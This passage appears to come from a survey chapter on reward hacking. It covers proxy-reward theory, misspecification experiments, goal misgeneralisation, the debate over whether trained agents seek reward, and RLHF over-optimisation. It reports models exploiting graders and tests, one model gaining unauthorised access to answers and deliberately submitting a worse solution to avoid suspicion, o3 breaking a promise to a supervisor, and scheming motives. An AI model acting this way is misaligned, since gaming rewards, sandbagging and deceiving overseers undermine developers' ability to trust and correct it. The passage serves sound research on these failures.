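Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If the agent can use any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one gives every policy the same return. A proxy that ranks policies in the same order as the true reward leads the agent to the same choices, while a proxy that gives every policy the same return leaves it nothing to learn.

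This is because the expected return is a sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. Each reward function therefore has a direction in which small changes to these frequencies increase the return fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change will increase one return and reduce the other, and an agent that can adjust its action probabilities freely can make that change.

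Restricting the agent to policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy does not help, because small changes are still possible within that group. Requiring nearly predictable behaviour does not help either. If the agent has only a finite number of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward, except when the visit frequencies of all the policies lie on one straight line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this exception as a small correction to the original theorem. When the frequencies lie on one line, two reward functions can only rank the policies in the same order or in opposite orders, unless one of the functions ranks them all equally.

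All of this assumes a finite number of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The definition is also very strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if no learning algorithm would ever find the policies that the proxy ranks wrongly, or if the difference in true reward is tiny. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that we cannot infer from hackability whether the agent's final policy is good or bad.

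In the tree model, ranking levels of competence by reward signal gives the same order as ranking them by the agent's length of life, but only up to a competence of 2/3. Above that, the two rankings differ. A lack of skill can therefore restrict an agent's policies enough to make a hackable proxy safe, but this protection disappears as the agent learns.

### Sudden failures in larger networks

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of whether more capable agents do worse when trained on flawed rewards. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID-19, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on these rewards. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many adjustable numbers as the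 smallest.

For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those, the fall was sudden and came with a clear change in behaviour. In one traffic task, cars joined a motorway from a slip road. The true objective was to keep journeys short, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway could then drive faster, which raised the average speed, but the passengers on the slip road were stuck.

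Because changes like this are abrupt, researchers may not be able to predict them from results on small networks. Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward may not help much either. Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation in most cases, even in fully trained agents that were earning less true reward.

The experiments also tested other kinds of capability. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy put too little weight on smooth movement. Making the network larger did no harm, but training it for longer, which at first raised both the proxy and the true reward, eventually did. In another traffic task, finer control over the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same.

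These results show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is, because the researchers designed the proxies to be flawed. Their choice of true objective is also debatable. In their insulin task, the proxy measured the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment, so many people would prefer what the larger networks did. Laidlaw and colleagues later treated health as the true objective and cost as part of the proxy.

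### Newer tests with language models

The tests from 2026 use much larger networks, and their results are more mixed. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images. The models were supposed to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones, but one of the reward functions scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. A much larger model evaluated the results.

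With this poor reward, the share of responses that the judge classed as reward hacking fell as the models grew:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Responses classed as reward hacking |
|---|---|
| 2 | 42.6% |
| 4 | 33.2% |
| 8 | 19.1% |
| 32 | 18.3% |

Greater size reduced the damage, but even the largest model's responses were worse after reinforcement learning than before it in 54.9 per cent of comparisons. A reward that also checked the content of the answer improved the average response at every model size.

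Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that the effect of size can depend on the source of the reward. They trained language models to write stories, using another model to judge which of two drafts was better. When the judge gave its verdict directly, larger writers did better. When it reasoned first, the largest writer, with 8 billion parameters, reached the highest quality of all but peaked at around step 130 of training and then declined. The writer with 4 billion parameters peaked at around step 320, and the two smallest were still near their best when training ended at about step 460. Larger writers may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner, but the paper did not establish the cause. It also measured quality with a third model rather than with human readers.

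*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) provides the clearest recent example of harm from further training. The researchers rewarded a language model for passing an incomplete set of programming tests and measured its real score with a complete set. Its score on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while its real score peaked at 0.49 after about 100 steps, then fell to 0.12. The incomplete tests had the same gaps from the beginning, but the model began to exploit them regularly only at about step 164. It had become able to reason about ways to exploit them some 60 steps earlier. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the same rise and fall in true reward when reward models are over-optimised.

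*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of failures in evaluating language models, warns against drawing general conclusions about model size from differences between models, because models also differ in their training, design and tasks. It reports that on a test of reward hacking with software tools, DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6 per cent of cases, while R1-Zero, a version of the same model with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. If that difference is typical, the amount of training on a reward may matter more than the size of the model.

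### When competence helps

Greater competence helps when the best way to earn the proxy reward is also a good way to achieve the true objective. In another version of Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. A few agents found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level and earned a high proxy reward without flying.

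Skill can also make honest work earn more reward than cheating. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes small language models that returned to reward hacking after solving problems properly for a time. When the researchers made the problems easier, one model kept solving them and never returned to hacking, but another, which solved fewer of them, still returned to it. The researchers also limited how many correct solutions could count in each round of training. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking.

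Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set that combined those features. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between the two scores was smaller, though it never disappeared. Letting agents work longer did not reliably close it, and sometimes widened it. Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of reward hacking, but some of it may exist because weaker models can't build a large program that works.

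*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a similar improvement. A series of increasingly capable agents tried to speed up small pieces of code, and the researchers then put the code into real programs to see whether the gains persisted. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55 per cent for the first agent to 39 and then 32 per cent for two later ones. It may have helped that the researchers deliberately selected the agents using a different signal from the one the agents were optimising. There were only 38 test cases, and the study does not identify which changes to the agents reduced the hacking.

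*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures that there may be a "capability trap", in which a more capable system gives its owner better results up to a threshold and worse ones just beyond it, unless the owner also improves the evaluation. The conjecture fits the tree model and the sudden failures in Pan and colleagues' experiments, but in the tests of coding agents, stronger systems have so far mostly done better.

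The tree model leaves out foresight, which is also a kind of competence. Suppose an agent learns over many lives and uses a discount factor of 0.99. Staying in the tree until it starves earns it about 18 in discounted reward, while spending two-thirds of its time there earns about 40. The agent would therefore learn to eat from the same flawed reward, because a dead agent collects no more reward for being in trees. Ackley and Littman's agents could not learn this, since they had only one life and learned from immediate changes in their evaluation.

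Foresight helps in the meadow because starvation also ends the proxy reward. In Marklund and colleagues' example, nothing interrupts the proxy reward for staying at the instrumental goal, so an agent that planned perfectly would stay there for ever.

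## Does the trained agent pursue the reward itself?

A perfect planner in Marklund and colleagues' example would stay at the instrumental goal because it had calculated that staying earns the most reward. Ackley and Littman's agents stayed in their trees without calculating anything. People say that both "optimise" reward, but the word can mean three different things:

- Training selects behaviour that scored well.
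- The trained agent seeks the things that earned reward, such as trees or food.
- The trained agent seeks the reward signal itself, and would give up the trees or the food to get it.

The update rules imply only that training optimises the reward signal. Whether the trained agent also seeks anything, and what it seeks, depends on the internal mechanisms that training has produced.

Suppose a person trains a cleaning robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. If the robot seeks tidy rooms, it will keep tidying after the person has left, but if it seeks the signal, it may ignore the rubbish and press the button itself.

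### Turner's case against reward as a goal

The robot comes from *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. Such an agent need not represent reward explicitly. Turner argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce reward optimisers.

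He argues that an update strengthens whatever inside the robot led to the rewarded action. While the robot is tidying, that is probably its ability to recognise rubbish, pick it up and find the bin. A thought such as "this will get the button pressed" grows stronger only if the robot already had that thought and it helped produce the action.

The robot may later find out what the button does, and could then predict that pressing it would make it press the button more often in future. But its training has not made that outcome attractive, and a robot that cared about tidy rooms would have a reason to avoid it, because constantly pressing the button would leave no time for tidying.

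Turner rejects the objection that training should favour agents devoted to reward because it favours whatever scores highest. Turner argues that training favours everything correlated with reward just as strongly. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red things. Evolution selected animals for fitness, but the animals it produced do not care above all about their number of descendants.

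This reply shows that selection for reward need not produce an agent that seeks reward, but not that such an agent is unlikely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes three kinds of AI system that could all score equally well in training. The first seeks reward. The second, which the paper calls scheming, has an unrelated long-term goal and earns reward only to keep its influence until it can pursue that goal. The third has a mix of narrower motives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the user in conversations, that together produce high-scoring behaviour.

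Since a single general motive and a patchwork of motives score equally, something other than the score must determine which one training produces. Varied training tasks may favour a single general motive, because a patchwork has gaps whenever a new kind of task appears. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, a patchwork may be enough. Mallen and Shlegeris also expect a language model's pretraining text to influence the result, and they do not expect training to find the highest-scoring behaviour.

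Sam Ringer makes part of Turner's argument more concrete in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learning algorithm uses the reward to change the model's weights, but the model never receives the reward. Ringer compares this to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest. Eventually the dogs sit on command, although none has ever been given a biscuit.

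The comparison shows that a score can shape behaviour without being anybody's goal. It is less accurate about how behaviour changes, since breeding selects among different dogs while a gradient update adjusts a single network. Ringer also points out that training can still produce deception. If people approve of answers without realising they are misleading, training will make such answers more common, whether or not the model wants approval.

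### Agents that do optimise reward

In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. These include REINFORCE and PPO, a more recent method that engineers often use to train large neural networks. Model-free methods do not use a model of the environment to predict the result of each action.

Some other methods do produce agents that pursue reward. Value iteration, for instance, repeatedly updates the value of every state from the values of neighbouring states. Turner notes that if a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would spread back from state to state until the agent set off to get it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of a million that is a thousand steps away still adds more than 40 to the value of the agent's current state. But this only works if the algorithm's model includes the drug. Q-learning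 has no such model, so the drug's reward produces an update only if the agent tries the drug.

An agent can also consult a reward function whenever it makes a decision. The bird in Sorg and colleagues' experiments did this when it planned where to look for worms. Such an agent is designed to pursue high reward. Turner accepts that this is also true of AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly maximises reward, but he knows of no real training method that leads to it.

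Even among planners, whether the agent pursues the reward itself depends on what it predicts. If the cleaning robot judges imagined futures with a stored rule that counts pieces of rubbish in bins, it has no reason to press the button, because pressing it doesn't raise the count. Pressing the button is an excellent plan if the robot instead predicts how often someone or something will press it.

Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, argues that the claim fails even when limited to model-free methods, because a model-free method can produce an agent that does its own learning and planning. His example is a game with two levers, only one of which gives a reward. REINFORCE can train a simple network with no inputs to pull the left lever every time. If somebody then stops the training and swaps which lever gives the reward, the network will keep pulling the left one for ever.

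The result is different for a network that has a memory, receives its past rewards as an input, and trains on a game in which the levers sometimes swap. Once training stops and its weights no longer change, it still switches levers after a few failures.

A calculation shows what such a network has to learn. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that they swap before each pull. A player who starts sure which lever is good should change after four failures in a row. After three, the chance that the levers have swapped is about 46 per cent, and the fourth failure raises it to about 77 per cent. REINFORCE does not perform this calculation, but it favours networks that behave as if they did.

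Ringer's description fits the network with no inputs but not the network with a memory, which receives its rewards and acts to get more of them. Branwen's example therefore shows that policy-gradient training can produce an agent that pursues reward, but not that it usually does. The game has no task apart from earning the payment, so it also cannot show whether the network would give up a finished task for a reward.

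### Plans that reward has not yet judged

Reward usually arrives after the agent has acted, so an agent that compares plans in advance needs something else to judge them by. In *Reward Function Design*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains that actor-critic agents generally use their learned value function for this. The value function's estimates can differ from the reward the agent would actually receive in a new situation, and an agent that thinks of original plans will often consider new situations.

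Carrying out a plan produces a reward, which corrects the value function for next time. For some plans, the correction comes too late. Byrnes gives the examples of an AI system's plan to copy itself to another computer and a plan to edit its own reward function.

He thinks the clearest cases of this disagreement come from people. Many people never try a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. Their brain's reward function would score the drug highly, but their value function gives the plan of taking it a low score. Some people with an alcohol addiction take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. In effect, they are editing their reward function to agree with their value function.

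Most of us would call this good judgement. But a designer relying on the reward function to control an agent would have a problem if the agent could overrule that function in the same way.

### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

An agent can also learn from a correct reward function and still pursue something else. **Goal misgeneralisation** occurs when an agent in a new environment keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on, and therefore earns little reward. If the agent merely gets stuck or acts incompetently, the failure is one of capability. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation.

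Their main experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places. The agent still made its way skilfully to the right-hand end but generally ignored the coin.

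The reward function correctly rewarded getting the coin. But in training, every agent that reached the coin had also run to the right, so going for the coin and running to the right earned the same reward. Running to the right was apparently easier to learn. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make the agent go for the coin wherever it was.

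Because the agent used an actor-critic method, Langosco and colleagues could also examine its value function, the critic. They gave the critic 950 images and found that its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. When they made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, but the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The reward was for getting the coin, but the critic gave the highest value to being at the wall, and the actor had learned to run right.

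This shows that knowing an agent's value function may not be enough to predict its behaviour. It does not contradict Byrnes, because a PPO agent uses its critic only to train, not to choose moves.

In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. The agent treated a means as an end even though the reward function was correct, unlike in Marklund and colleagues' example, where the reward function itself rewarded a means as if it were an end.

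Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether an agent has a goal. It compares how well the agent's path fits two explanations, one in which the agent is heading for some goal and one in which it is following a fixed rule without a goal. In a small grid world, when an agent reliably walked to where the goal used to be, the test gave a probability of over 99 per cent that it was pursuing a goal. For an agent that got stuck after its starting position changed, the probability was about 7 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

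### What the tree-dwellers were seeking

The agents that starved in their trees did well according to a faulty evaluation function, so they are not an example of goal misgeneralisation. The CoinRun agent is an example, because it did badly according to a correct reward function.

The agents could not have been seeking their reward signal either. In Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's version of the simulation, the action network does not receive the evaluation. It has a single layer that turns its current inputs into a direction, so it cannot predict the evaluation that would follow a move and choose accordingly.

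Suppose an agent has already learned to stay near trees. If somebody then switched off its learning and gave it a new evaluation network that scored trees as bad, the agent would keep moving towards trees exactly as before.

Of the three meanings of "optimises", the one about training applies fully to the tree-dwellers. We can also reasonably say that they sought trees, if we mean only that they tended to move towards trees and stay there. Nobody has reported whether they would have detoured around a wall to reach one. They starved without having any concept of reward.

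### Language models that exploit their graders

Language models are different because they are trained on text about rewards, graders and AI training before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since said that he did not fully appreciate this in 2022. If a model can already reason about reward, reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimiser.

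Researchers have found many cases of models thinking about their graders, which are the automated processes that score their work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, collect several from Anthropic's reports on its own models:

- Early in training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adapted its answers.
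- A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
- In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader, even where it never mentioned one.
- When researchers interfered with Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

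Turner replies that behaviour like this does not reveal what goal a model ultimately pursues. Most of what people call reward hacking is unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. A model that has only learned to make tests pass would do the same. Even if a model writes that it is acting "to get higher reward", it may be using "reward" loosely for doing well, or repeating the way people write about AI. It may also be pursuing reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

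He also cites an experiment in which Anthropic led a model step by step towards editing its own reward function. The model edited it in far fewer than 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. This is evidence against reward-seeking in that model, but the experiment dates from 2024 and later models are much more capable.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for evidence that does not depend on what a model writes. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure it, they changed those beliefs by training two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, graders preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only the preferences,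 not how an AI system behaves.

The graders and users in the test must have conflicting preferences. In early tests without this conflict, models that learned one group's preferences often generalised them to others, so a change in behaviour did not show which group's preferences the models were aiming to satisfy.

The researchers applied this method to four stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI model, before it had any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader over training, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the model's choices changed much less. This difference makes it less likely that the later versions were just better at absorbing the documents.

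In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could not finish its task without it. The documents now described a conflict between completing tasks and being honest, with OpenAI's leadership always taking the opposite side from the grader. The model broke its promise this often:

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
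|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87 per cent is close to how often the late model broke its promise before reading any of the documents. So learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed the model's behaviour little, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped the deception.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where they could cheat by changing the tests. In one coding evaluation, this training increased the grader's influence on gpt-oss-120b from 33 to 86 percentage points, and on Kimi K2.5 from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the ways of cheating that these models had learned, so the training had apparently taught them something more general than those methods.

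These results are hard to explain if the models were only repeating habits that had once earned reward. Nobody rewarded them for following the documents, yet their behaviour changed with their beliefs about the grader. But the results do not show that the models valued reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues say their measure cannot distinguish that from pleasing the grader for some other reason.

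In most of these tests, the model could do its task whichever side it took, so they do not show a reward optimiser as Turner defines it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account, includes a case that comes closer. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray data suggested that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4. This is a single example chosen by the researchers, and their evidence for an increase during training comes from only one run, mostly on short programming tasks.

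### An experiment to separate the motives

To find out what a trained model is seeking, researchers need situations in which different motives lead to different behaviour. They should first stop training the model, so that any change in behaviour comes from the model itself. They can then change its beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, and see whether its behaviour changes too.

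A harder choice is needed to find out whether the model wants the reward for its own sake. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Alex Mallen describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own training in an isolated setting. The model can set its reward to the maximum, but it knows that the developers may then decide not to deploy it. The likely results of the two tests are:

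| What guides the model | The model learns that the grader's preferences have changed | The model can take maximum reward but will not be deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Habits that earned reward | No change until training resumes | Works as usual |
| Doing what the user asked | Still does what the user asked | Does the task |
| Reward in the current episode | Follows the grader | Takes the reward |
| Influence after deployment | Follows the grader if this helps it get deployed | Refuses the reward |

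The bottom row includes both models that value being deployed and schemers that want influence for some other purpose, so the test would not distinguish between them.

Turner has said what result would prove him wrong. After ordinary reinforcement learning, and without instructions to maximise reward, a model would have to choose higher reward over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time in a wide range of tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for instance by changing the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. Repeating the test with a model never trained on text about AI would help show whether the motive came from reinforcement learning or from imitating what people write about AI.

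The main practical difficulty is getting the model to believe the offer. It may expect the developers to interrupt it and train it to behave differently. If they train it on such tests, it may learn to distrust them. Models can also recognise a test and give the answer they think the testers want. When Højmark and colleagues described the conflicting preferences of graders and users directly in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way users preferred.

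Invented documents could also help here by convincing a model that developers keep their word in honest tests. The tests would still have to cover different kinds of work, because a model that takes the reward in a coding task might refuse it in an ordinary conversation.

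## Reward models learned from human judgement

Many of the graders that score language models during training are trained networks. Nobody has a formula for a clear explanation or a tactful reply, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer, and a network can learn to predict their choices. Its scores can serve as the reward signal for training a language model. Engineers call the network a **reward model** and the procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

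*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes reward modelling as separating what an agent should achieve from how it achieves it. The approach assumes that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing one. If both assumptions hold, people can train an agent to do things they could not do themselves.

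The method can be very effective. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recounts a 2022 result in which people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to those of a model with 175 billion parameters that had not been trained this way.

### From comparisons to scores

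A typical training run has four stages:

1. A language model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A person chooses the better one.
3. A second network, usually a language model altered to output a single number, learns to give higher scores to the answers people chose.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the first model to write answers that score highly.

The third stage needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

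P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the predicted probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as r(A) − r(B) grows.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula predicts that a person will choose A with a probability of 0.69. Training then tries to reduce the loss, which is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the scores were free to move on their own, one update with a learning rate of 0.1 would change them as follows:

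| The person chooses | Predicted probability of that choice | Loss | New score of A | New score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.23 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 0.47 |

The scores move more than twice as far when the choice was a surprise. In a real network, these scores cannot change independently of other answers' scores, because training changes weights that all answers share. If the chosen answer, A, was also the longer one, the update may raise the scores of long answers in general.

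Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The differences reflect how consistently people prefer one answer to the other, not how much is at stake. If 70 per cent of people choose answer A over answer B, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An answer with a dangerous mistake can get the higher score if only a third of people notice the mistake.

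In the fourth stage, an algorithm such as PPO treats each answer as a short episode and uses its score as the reward. A simpler method, **best-of-n** sampling, does not change the policy's weights. It generates n answers from the policy and keeps the one to which the reward model gives the highest score.

### How the parts correspond to the simulations

The parts of RLHF correspond closely to those of Ackley and Littman's simulation:

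| | The 1991 simulation | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation function | Inherited evaluation network | Reward model |
| Learner | Action network | Language model |
| Standard that matters | Fitness | What people would approve of on reflection |
| What shapes the evaluation function | Births and deaths | Recorded human choices |
| Who can correct it while the learner learns | Nobody | The designers |

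The last row is the most important difference, because designers can test a reward model, collect new comparisons and retrain it partway through a run. Leike and colleagues intended people to keep giving feedback while the agent trained. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), however, Wolf and colleagues found that retraining slows over-optimisation but that each further round helps less.

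Designers also have to notice that something is wrong, whereas in the simulation a harmful evaluation function could kill the agent that had it whether or not anybody understood why. A reward model learns from people's judgements, which can also be wrong. In a 2017 experiment, human feedback taught a simulated robot hand to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. The reward model may have predicted those people's choices perfectly. So there are two possible gaps, one between the reward model's scores and people's choices, and another between those choices and what people would approve of if they knew more.

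Another difference is that a language model can already write fluently and persuasively before this training begins, whereas early clumsiness protected Ackley and Littman's agents.

### Why errors gather where training pushes

People can compare only answers that a model has already written, so the reward model learns from the output of earlier policies. Its scores are most reliable for answers similar to those, but training changes the policy so that it writes different ones.

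Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, because no comparison showed otherwise. The policy can then keep raising its score by writing longer answers, well past the length readers would have preferred. Gao and colleagues had seen this happen in other experiments.

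To say how far a policy has moved, researchers usually use the **KL divergence** (short for Kullback–Leibler):

KL = sum over answers z of π(z) × ln(π(z) / π₀(z))

π₀(z) is the probability that the starting policy gives answer z, and π(z) is the probability after training. The logarithm measures how many times more likely the answer has become, and the sum averages this over the answers that the new policy gives. KL is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows quickly when the policy concentrates on answers that used to be rare.

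An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how an apparently good reward model can fail. A policy has three possible answers to a prompt, and the reward model gives 60 per cent of the weight to true quality and 40 per cent to surface appeal:

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Surface appeal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
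| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Flashy | 2% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 |

This reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.82 with quality on the starting policy's answers. The model gives a badly wrong score only to the flashy answer, which that policy rarely produces.

Now suppose that training maximises the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence. The best policy for this goal gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(z) × e^(r(z)/λ). A smaller λ means stronger optimisation:

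| λ | Good | Fair | Flashy | KL | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 3.05 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mostly replaces the fair answer with the good one, which is a real improvement. Once the fair answer is almost gone, training can raise the reward further only by replacing the good answer with the flashy one. The reward model's scores don't change during training, but the policy now mostly gives the flashy answer, the only one whose score is misleading.

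Random errors are less harmful. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward and the noise both follow bell curves with the same spread, the true reward still rises, but only about half as much as the proxy. For the true reward to fall, the errors must follow some other pattern, such as growing worse as the policy moves away from the original answers.

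*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis of methods that select among finished answers. In that analysis, when the proxy was flawed, quality could rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues made the foundational measurement of this effect in 2022. Measuring the true reward throughout training would have required far too many human judgements, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of these labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

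The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gold score R well:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The number α describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation then reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak, reaching its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

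For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to that point, and its prediction held when they then tested it with up to 60,000 answers per prompt, where the KL divergence is about 10.

Larger reward models did better. With reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as the size increased, so the peak came later and was higher. Training on four times as many comparisons also helped a lot, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance.

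Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, since it was better to begin with, but the gold scores of both peaked at about the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Pan and colleagues, in contrast, found that their larger networks exploited flawed rewards more, but Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

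KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning increased KL much more than best-of-n did for the same gain in proxy score, and it eventually reached a higher gold score. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour greatly.

The experiment measured only the gap between the reward model and the gold model whose choices it learned from. Those choices were correct by definition, so the curves leave out failures that can occur in real training when people are fooled, as they were by the robot hand.

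The effect also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the policy directly on people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences are used to measure quality. Answer quality can begin to fall before training has finished its first pass through the comparisons.

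### How much more data helps

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* updates the 2022 experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

This peak rose very slowly, roughly with the square root of ln M. On this curve, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 raises the peak as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. The pattern was much the same for all three proxy sizes and held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the choices.

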